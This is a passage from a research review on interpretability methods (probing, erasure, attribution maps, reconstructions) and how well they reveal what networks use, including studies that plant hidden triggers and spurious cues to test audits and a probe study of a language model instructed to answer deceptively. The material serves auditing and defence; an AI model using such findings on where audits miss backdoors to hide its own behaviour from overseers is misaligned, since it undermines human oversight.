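Onoo and colleagues attribute this tolerance mainly to redundancy, which is another reason to distinguish recoverable information from used information. Suppose a layer stores the sum of two samples 100 times, and noise shifts each copy independently by about 1. A reconstruction that averages the copies is off by about 0.1, while a later layer that depends on a single copy is off by about 1. So a listener could hear a nearly perfect reconstruction from activations that would make the model fail.

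### Good reconstruction and accessible content

If most information is recoverable somehow, models may differ more in how easily a reader can find it. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan and Qiu (2026) compared six networks pretrained on ECGs (heart traces). They used sparse autoencoders, which convert a layer's activations into a usually much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuild the activations from that list. The reconstruction scores therefore measure how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations, not the heart traces.

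They trained 450 of these autoencoders on 21,799 ECGs. For each of 49 clinical measurements, such as heart rate, they found the single feature that tracked it best and tested that feature on new patients. They also trained ordinary probes that could use the whole layer.

| Network | Rebuilding the activations (1 is perfect) | Clinical content: best single feature (average correlation) | Clinical content: probe on the whole layer (average correlation) |
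|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.985 | 0.272 | 0.665 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.972 | 0.351 | 0.726 |
| CSFM | 0.964 | 0.266 | 0.651 |
| ECG-FM | 0.940 | 0.331 | 0.766 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.936 | 0.331 | 0.764 |
| ST-MEM | 0.916 | 0.314 | 0.725 |

HuBERT-ECG ranked first for reconstruction but second to last for clinical content in single features. ECG-JEPA did well on both, so a network can have both qualities, but their rank correlation across the six networks is about −0.09, which is close to no relationship. The same two networks led when Duan and Qiu repeated the comparison on 100,000 ECGs from another collection, with seven measurements. The probes also show that much of the clinical information is spread over many numbers, so no single feature would reveal it.

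An autoencoder can get a high reconstruction score and still lose something important, because the score mostly reflects whatever varies most. If 99% of the variation in a layer comes from the size of the heartbeat and 1% from a sign of disease, an autoencoder that loses the sign completely can still score 0.99. A reconstructed heart trace could have the same problem, since its large spikes dominate any overall measure of similarity, while a diagnosis may depend on a slight shift between them. Duan and Qiu did not reconstruct traces, so their evidence on this is indirect. We also can't tell from the ranking which clinical measurements a diagnosis made with these networks would depend on.

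### An audit of EEG networks

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies both probing and erasure to networks that process brain signals. The researchers, from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and four universities, began with 63 features that clinicians and neuroscientists already use, including the energy in each frequency band, the irregularity of the signal and the coordination between electrodes. They tested three networks, CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM, each pretrained on large collections of unlabelled EEG and then adapted to five tasks. This gave 945 combinations of feature, network and task.

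They first trained a linear probe to predict each feature from each of a network's 12 layers. They counted a feature as encoded in a layer if the probe's accuracy passed a fixed threshold and was clearly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled or random values. This was true of 847 feature-layer pairs (90%), and every feature was encoded in at least one layer.

For each of these 847, they went to the layer where the probe worked best, removed the directions in the activations that varied with the feature, and ran the rest of the network unchanged. A feature passed if removing it reliably lowered the network's score on test data, after a correction for the number of features tested, and did so by more than removing random directions. Of the combinations, 648 passed and 199 did not. So in almost a quarter of the cases where a probe succeeded, erasure did not support the claim that the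 network used the feature. An expert who recognised the same features in a reconstruction would have no better grounds for that claim.

The researchers then asked how much of each network's performance the features that passed could account for. They trained a simple classifier on those features alone, and another on the same number of columns of random numbers, and calculated

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{features}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{network}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

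where each $S$ is a score on the task. For CSBrain's detection of depression, the scores were 0.984, 0.477 and 0.998 for the features, the random numbers and the network, so the features recovered 97% of the network's advantage. The average over all networks and tasks was 79.3%.

The paper also gives scores for a much simpler classifier that uses only the energy in five standard frequency bands, whether or not those features passed the erasure test. Putting its scores into the same formula gives the last column of this table.

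| Task | Combinations that passed erasure (of 189) | Share recovered by the features that passed | Share recovered by five band energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 137 | 99% | 98% |
| Sleep stages | 158 | 94% | 80% |
| Seizure detection | 137 | 81% | 91% |
| Seizure type | 134 | 66% | 83% |
| Stress | 82 | 56% | 57% |
| All tasks | 648 of 945 | 79% | 82% |

The five band energies did slightly better on average than the features that had passed the erasure test. The 79.3% therefore mainly shows that familiar EEG features contain most of the information these tasks need. It is weak evidence that the networks use those features, because a separate classifier can reach a similar score by other means. The exception is sleep staging, where the longer list helped considerably. Seizure type had only 109 training recordings, so a classifier with many features could easily have learned patterns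 that did not hold for new patients.

### How erasure can mislead

The erasure results are better evidence of use, but they are hard to interpret because many EEG features rise and fall together. Suppose that, in the layer that outputs a sum and a difference, the two have a correlation of 0.8 across recordings. A linear eraser then can't make the difference unreadable without also removing part of the sum, because the sum predicts the difference fairly well. What remains of the sum has a correlation of only 0.6 with the original. If the network uses only the sum, its score still falls, and the difference passes the test. A pass therefore means that the network uses the feature or something that varies with it. The researchers checked that near-duplicate features did not distort their comparison of whole families of features, but the total of 648 passes counts every feature separately.

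An edit can also damage a network in ways that have little to do with the feature removed. Removing any one of at least five different features lowered LaBraM's score for seizure type from 0.70 to about 0.17, below the 0.40 scored by the classifier trained on random numbers. Such similar drops suggest that the edits produced activations unlike those the later layers were trained on, rather than that the network needed each of these features.

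Failing the test is also ambiguous, because the network may still use the feature. On the stress task, only six of the 63 features passed for CSBrain, compared with 47 for CBraMod, but the test set had only 192 EEG segments, so a small drop in performance could easily have gone undetected. A network may also store the same information in two places. If a layer stores the sum twice and the next layer takes the larger copy, setting just one copy to zero changes nothing.

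Zhang, Bietti and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in AION-1, which they used to estimate how far away galaxies are (*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, 2026). The model's estimates are better when it receives an image of the galaxy as well as its brightness. Most of this improvement arises in the first of the model's 12 blocks, which contains 12 attention heads, small units that work in parallel. They probed each head for how spread out the galaxy was. The probe clearly worked best on one head, but removing that head hardly affected the distance estimates.

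The model did use this property, however. When the researchers replaced the images with compact blobs of the same brightness, the model's accuracy ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.93 to 0.56, well below the 0.87 it achieved without any image. Accuracy fell most for the most spread-out galaxies, which suggests that the model relied on their extent and that the blobs had not simply confused it. The information was distributed across several heads, and after the researchers erased it, a probe could read it again one layer later.

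Dust showed the opposite pattern. Probes could only weakly detect how much dust dimmed a galaxy, but most of the benefit from images depended on one head, especially for the dustiest galaxies. An auditor who ranked the heads by probe accuracy would have chosen the wrong one. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues tested several astronomical calculations that the necessary head might perform, and none explained its behaviour.

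*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many probes can be equally accurate while reading different directions in a layer, so their accuracy does not show which direction the model uses, if any. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a truthfulness probe reads with what affects the model's answer in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe into features. Of the 100 features that mattered most to the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

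They then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer switched between "True" and "False". Over five repetitions, removing features important to both the probe and the model switched 10.5% of answers on average. Removing the same number of features important only to the probe switched 5.9%, and removing random ones switched 1.0%. Removing larger groups of the shared features switched up to 27%. On data they had not used to choose the features, the gap was narrower, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe features, so features important mainly to the probe still had some influence on the answers.

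Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the model still gave valid answers and that removing the shared features changed its activations only slightly. A similar check would help explain LaBraM's collapse. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers drew no conclusion from an attempt to steer a language model because it failed a similar check they had set in advance.

### What probes leave out

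Defenders of inspection point out that probing and erasure can miss features nobody has thought to name, such as the activity slower than 0.5 cycles per second that Schirrmeister and Ball noticed. The lowest frequency band in the 2026 audit starts at 0.5, and none of the audit's 63 features isolates anything slower, so it could have run without error on their network and still not pointed to this activity.

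Named properties can also be mere correlates. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, investigated why CLIP represents paintings by people and by AI differently. The two groups separate along the directions in which the representations vary most. Asperti trained models to predict a painting's position along these directions from measurable properties, such as the directions of edges in each part of the picture, and then altered paintings to change the predicted position. Many sets of properties gave excellent predictions, but altering paintings this way produced no meaningful result.

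Asperti calls this step inversion and concludes that prediction accuracy needs to be read alongside it. Unlike feature inversion, it changes an existing image to move its representation. It also gives information about cause, which feature inversion does not, because changing a property that merely accompanies the real one does not help the search. An expert looking at ordinary reconstructions would not have the same protection against mistaking a correlated property for the real one.

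The same study also found that barely visible changes to a painting can move its representation a long way. Asperti adjusted paintings through CLIP, changing no pixel by more than 5% of the full range, and the results looked almost identical to the originals. One painting nevertheless went from 0.03 to 0.43 along the main direction, when most of the others examined started between −0.45 and −0.11. A domain expert can't name a property that is invisible, however much it affects the model.

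### A reader that learned to miss a word

Researchers have also tried replacing both the probe and the expert with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. An auditor can ask the oracle about information that a model's outputs don't reveal, without training a new probe for each possibility. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tests how reliable the oracle's answers are.

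They trained copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy gave hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained activation oracles on different models and asked them to name the secret word. Training an oracle on the activations of the "leaf" model made it worse at finding "leaf", although one might expect the opposite. For models trained only on the game and willing to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret word named it 35% of the time.

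The oracles still had the information, since a probe could identify the word from an oracle's own activations far more often than the 20% expected from guessing among five words. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23, the correct word became more likely again, which suggests that those layers help suppress it. One plausible reason is that the word left a trace in all the activations used for training, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

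The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the experiment used only one base model and five words. For the probes on the word-guessing models, the training and test examples came from the same models, so the probes may have recognised the model rather than the word.

Human experts could develop similar blind spots for something present in every reconstruction they hear, such as microphone hum. An average hit rate might not reveal this, because these oracles could often find other words while missing the one they had been trained around.

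### What each method can answer

| Method | What a positive result shows | What it cannot show | What a negative result may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a reconstruction | The layer kept a detail, if controls rule out the decoder as its source | Whether the model uses the detail | The layer lost it, the decoder failed to recover it, or the expert missed it |
| Probing | A reader can predict a named property from the layer | Whether the model uses the property, or whether the probe relies on a correlate | The layer lost the property, or holds it in a form the probe can't read |
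| Erasure | The output depends on something the edit removed | Whether that was the named property, a correlate or the general health of the network | The model doesn't use the property, has another copy of it, or showed an effect too small to detect |

A detail can also be useful to a model even if an expert can't recognise it. This may have happened in the birdsong network, where reconstructions from the later layers sounded like noise. None of these methods gives a complete list of what a model uses.

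Researchers could test whether Schirrmeister and Ball's original network relied on slow activity by filtering this activity out of the test recordings and running the filtered recordings through the network without retraining it. As a control, they could remove an equally strong part of the signal from another frequency band. If the network used slow activity, its accuracy should fall further than in the control, with the largest drop on recordings where slow activity had pointed to the right diagnosis.

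## Finding known faults: comparison with attribution

To measure how often inspection finds faults, researchers need networks whose faults they already know, so they plant some. They might paste a hospital's tag onto every training X-ray in one category, confirm that the trained network follows the tag, and ask people what is wrong with the network. They can then count hits and misses, and if they include fault-free networks, they can count false alarms too.

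Most audits have no such ground truth. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence* describes a network that classifies fast heart rhythms by their mechanism. Attribution maps highlighted atrial activity, the part of the trace that the researchers expected to matter. They took this as a reason to be more confident in using the network clinically. They may be right, but they didn't compare these maps with maps from a network known to be faulty.

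### What a heat map shows

Attribution methods usually display their scores as a heat map laid over the input. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) distinguishes two main families. Gradient methods calculate how the output responds to very small changes in each part of the input. Perturbation methods simulate removing a part, for example by covering it, and record how the output changes.

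These methods can disagree about the same input. Suppose a network outputs the sum of two samples but never more than 5, and the recording is (6, 2):

| Method | Score of first sample | Score of second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion (set one sample to 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.75 | 1.25 |

The output is at its limit of 5, so a tiny change to either sample has no effect and both gradients are 0. Removing the first sample lowers the output from 5 to 2, while removing the second leaves it at 5. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input $x'$, here silence, and averages the gradient as the input grows to its full size:

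$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The gradient is 1 until the sum reaches 5, which happens five-eighths of the way, so the scores are 6 × 5/8 and 2 × 5/8. All three calculations are correct, but someone who saw only one map could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the second sample.

A heat map also shows where in an image the network responds but not what it responds to, as Lang and colleagues objected. The same bright patch could appear over a hospital tag whether the network responds to the letters or to any white rectangle in that corner. A synthesised image might distinguish the two by showing either letters or a blank rectangle.

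### Maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and redrew the maps at each stage. The maps changed substantially for the plain gradient and for Grad-CAM, which highlights large regions using the last convolutional layer. But maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random.

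Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map. The method multiplies the averaged gradients by the input, so the input's shape remains visible in the map. For example, if a recording is (0, 3, 0, 1) and the averaged gradients are (2, −1, 5, 1), the map is (0, −3, 0, 1). If the gradients are (−4, 2, 1, −3) instead, the map is (0, 6, 0, −3). The signs are opposite, but both maps highlight the second and fourth samples because the others are silent.

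In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. Some heat maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The researchers cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input. If so, its maps are a kind of reconstruction, and they look sensible for the same reason that reconstructions from untrained networks do.

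*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the data. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. A convincing map is weak evidence when a photograph shows a single object, because any method that traces outlines will highlight that object.

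### A cue that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three kinds of cue in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding a cue moved more than 85% of other images into the category linked to that cue. In a sound network, no cue moved more than 10%.

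They first gave four attribution methods images that contained the tag, and measured how closely each map matched the tag's location, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For dog images, the four methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 on faulty networks and 0.73 to 0.81 on sound ones. The plain gradient matched the tag better in the sound network, even though that network did not use the tag. A bright patch over the tag was therefore almost no evidence of a fault. The difference was clearer for hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 on faulty networks and 0.46 on sound ones. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's reliance on blur.

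The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible misleading cues and told the other group nothing. The table gives median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
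|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad averages the heat maps of several noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a named concept, such as "hospital tag", so, like probing, it can test only for concepts someone has already thought of. Only people who had both a warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Heat maps may have raised some doubts, since they lowered the network's median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale.

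*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) studied 54 people and found that they judged whether a network was defective mainly from its predictions, even when they also had heat maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal cues that nobody suspects.

### Twelve faults in one classifier

Synthesised inputs have an advantage when nobody suspects the cue, because they don't require an image that contains it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 faults in the image classifier ResNet-50. Four were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label any picture a bullfrog. Four were styles, such as redrawing a picture in the texture of jelly beans. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, and a photograph containing one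 was labelled a cicada. The patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time and the objects 31% to 43%.

The researchers used nine methods to synthesise images that would set off each fault, and showed people ten images per fault. Participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 people judged each method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine, for a total of 1,000 people. With the best single method, participants chose correctly 49% of the time. Assuming they either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it about 42% of the time. Showing all the images together worked slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

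No method helped people find the styles, even though the styles set off the fault far more reliably than the everyday objects did. Visualising units inside the network was less effective than visualising the output. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually affects many units together, and that pictures of single units also show a lot that is unrelated to the fault.

Casper and colleagues scored 16 attribution methods by computer and did not show the maps to the 1,000 participants. They used images that already contained one of the patches and measured how well each map matched the patch's location. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector. Starting with such images made the task easier in one respect, since an auditor who doesn't know about a fault may have no image that triggers it. But the scoring may also have understated how useful the maps are, because a map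 can correlate poorly with the patch's exact pixels and still draw a person's attention to it. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether attribution maps or reconstructed inputs help people more.

*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) describes a test in which eleven people used attribution to try to pick the more accurate of two networks. The researchers had damaged one network by randomising some of its weights. On photographs, participants did no better than chance when they used integrated gradients or occlusion. They beat chance only with a method that scored groups of neighbouring pixels and showed how the groups combined.

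*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that invited other researchers to improve on the 49%. Yun's team set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches that fooled the network. The competition also included four secret faults, each triggered by an everyday object. Entrants could use any method to find them, but the organisers' page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, allowed only one guess per fault. Across five teams, there were 15 correct answers out of a possible 20. Two teams found all four faults, which were triggered by a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. These were specialists who knew the faults existed, but they had no list of options to choose from.

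One of the two perfect scores came from *TextCAVs* (2024), a method that produces no images. It converts words into directions inside the network and measures how strongly the output responds to each. To find the faults automatically, it searches for words that affect the suspect network but not a fault-free network trained on the same categories, which an auditor will not always have. Styles remained hard to find in the competition too.

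More recent methods try to find misleading cues with little or no human inspection. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced connected features inside a network and found the misleading cue in each of seven categories where researchers had already reported one. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automatically linked graffiti to freight cars and bird feeders to hummingbirds, matching earlier reports. These faults are more realistic than planted ones, but nobody has a complete list of them, so we can't tell how many the methods missed.

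### Evidence spread across a signal

All of these tests used images. Decker and colleagues studied networks that detect cracks in the outer ring of a ball bearing from its vibrations, and found that heat maps of such signals can be incomprehensible. Each time a ball rolls over the crack, the machine rings briefly. If this happens 80 times a second, a recording from their study, which lasts a quarter of a second and contains 16,000 values, would include 20 impacts. The sign of a crack is the even spacing of these impacts, which no single value can show, so a heat map that scores the values one at a time becomes a scatter of colour.

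Engineers normally trace the outline of the vibration, called its envelope, and measure how strongly it repeats at each frequency. A crack then appears as a peak at 80 cycles per second, with others at multiples of 80. Decker and colleagues produced heat maps in this form without retraining the network, by adding a conversion step in front of it:

$$\tilde{f}(z; r) = f(\varphi(z, r))$$

Here $z$ is the envelope's spectrum, $r$ is the remaining information needed to rebuild the waveform, and $\varphi$ rebuilds it. The original network $f$ still receives a waveform, but an attribution method applied to $\tilde{f}$ scores frequencies. For one cracked bearing, the attribution map for a convolutional network now showed a clear spike at the rate of the impacts. A simpler network that had missed the crack relied on several unrelated frequencies.

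This partly makes up for the fact that heat maps show only location. A high score 0.1 seconds into a waveform means little, but a high score at the rate of the impacts points to a physical cause. A reconstructed waveform would probably be as hard to read as the original, so an engineer should also see its envelope spectrum.

The maps also gave some indication of how well the networks would perform. The network that relied most on the expected frequencies detected 96% of real faults after training on artificial ones, compared with 81% and 64% for the other two. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers didn't test whether engineers could use the maps. The networks relied much less on the expected frequencies when detecting cracks that the engineers' standard analysis misses, so an inspector who looked only for peaks at those frequencies would not learn how the networks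 found these cracks.

### Where each approach finds more

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, compared attribution with a close relative of feature inversion on the same faulty networks. Their *caricatures* start from a photograph $x$ and search for an image that exaggerates its representation $\Phi(x)$ at a chosen layer:

$$x_{\text{car}} = \arg\max_{x'} \; \langle \Phi(x'), \Phi(x) \rangle$$

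In practice, the search also uses a regulariser. The researchers reconstructed 50 ordinary photographs using each of 24 altered networks and 12 normal ones. They counted an altered network as detected if its reconstructions differed more from those of the normal networks than any normal network's did. The table shows the subtler faults, most of which hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images.

| Planted fault | Altered networks | Detected with caricatures | Detected with integrated gradients |
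|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger that causes a wrong label | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Category number printed on training images | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One category missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures revealed all the networks with hidden triggers, and integrated gradients revealed all those that relied on printed numbers. Neither approach was better overall, and neither detected the missing categories. Attribution was almost perfect at identifying which images set off a hidden trigger, while caricatures from most layers were not much better than chance.

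Software measured all these differences, so an expert might not notice them, or might see that a picture looks odd but be unable to say what is wrong. The comparison also needs a set of normal networks, which an auditor usually lacks.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, ran the closest test with people. They invented two kinds of block animal that differed in the position of their legs, and trained an invertible network to tell them apart. In the training images, colour and block shape were also linked to the kind of animal, but background and posture were not. One group of participants saw images made by shifting a representation towards one answer and inverting it exactly. A second group saw highlighted regions, similar to heat maps, for concepts that software had found in the network. A third saw only a grid of ordinary images sorted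 by the network's output. The table shows how many of the 192 participants in the final analysis correctly judged whether each feature mattered to the network.

| Feature | Did it matter? | Image grid | Inverted images | Highlighted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
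| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |

People did far better with inverted images than with highlighted regions. The highlights often covered the whole animal, so people could not tell whether its colour, shape or posture mattered. But inverted images were not significantly better overall than the plain grid. They helped people notice colour, but also led more people to think, wrongly, that the background mattered, because it changed slightly from image to image. The inversion was exact, so these false alarms did not come from a generative prior.

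Averaged over the features, people called a relevant feature relevant 91% of the time with inverted images and 79% with the grid. They wrongly called an irrelevant feature relevant 25% of the time with inverted images and 17% with the grid. The grid therefore gave slightly stronger evidence that a feature mattered, with a likelihood ratio of 4.7 for a verdict of "relevant", compared with 3.6 for inverted images. But inverted images gave stronger evidence that a feature did not matter. Starting from even odds, a verdict of "irrelevant" left an 11% chance that the feature mattered with inverted images and a 20% chance with the grid.

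Generated counterfactuals add a further difficulty because they may reflect the generator's prior instead of the classifier, as *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) checked for this by training classifiers to detect one known feature of a skin lesion. They then generated images that strengthened one feature at a time and recorded which change affected each classifier most.

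Their first attempt failed. They had trained one classifier to detect a blue-whitish veil, but the audit identified blood vessels and pigmentation instead. The veil was so rare that the two groups of training images differed much more in their blood vessels than in the veil, so the classifier had probably learned the features the audit identified rather than the one the researchers intended. After they matched the groups on the other features, the audit identified the correct feature in all 16 new classifiers, while TCAV did so in 11.

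Rahman and colleagues also audited 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels, and even these showed statistically significant responses to some features. Significance was therefore a poor sign that a classifier used a feature. A better sign was the size of the response relative to the normal variation in the classifier's output. Software analyzed all the images, so the study doesn't show whether dermatologists would have named the right features.

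### Testing domain experts

None of these studies tested whether people with years of experience reading a kind of data can find a planted fault. Sixt and colleagues avoided the issue by inventing animals that anyone could learn to recognise within minutes. Clinical studies mostly address a different question. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding heat maps raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The neurosurgeons were diagnosing patients, so we don't know whether the maps would have helped them find a fault in the AI.

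Cardiologists would be a natural group to test, but they might not be able to perceive the planted fault. In *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, three doctors looked at 134 pairs of heart traces from people of the same age and tried to pick the trace for which a network had estimated the higher age. They did no better than chance, and feedback on their answers didn't help. If doctors can't see a pattern in the original traces, they probably won't recognise it in a reconstruction either.

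Researchers could match traces on age, heart rate and recording device, then add a faint mains hum to every training trace with one diagnosis. They would confirm that the network relies on the hum, and train a second network on unaltered traces for comparison. One group of cardiologists would see only traces sorted by the network's output. The second would also see heat maps over the signal in the form they normally read, and the third would see reconstructions. All the cardiologists should describe any fault in their own words before seeing a list of options, because a list would suggest possibilities they might never have considered.

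If heat maps led 50% of cardiologists to the fault and reconstructions led 75%, the study would need about 55 cardiologists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each of them to judge many networks would require fewer people, but anyone who has found one planted fault will start looking for others. The simplest solution is to tell everyone at the start that any of the networks may be faulty, without saying how. An auditor would likewise already be looking for faults, but this design wouldn't show whether a busy doctor would notice one in everyday use.
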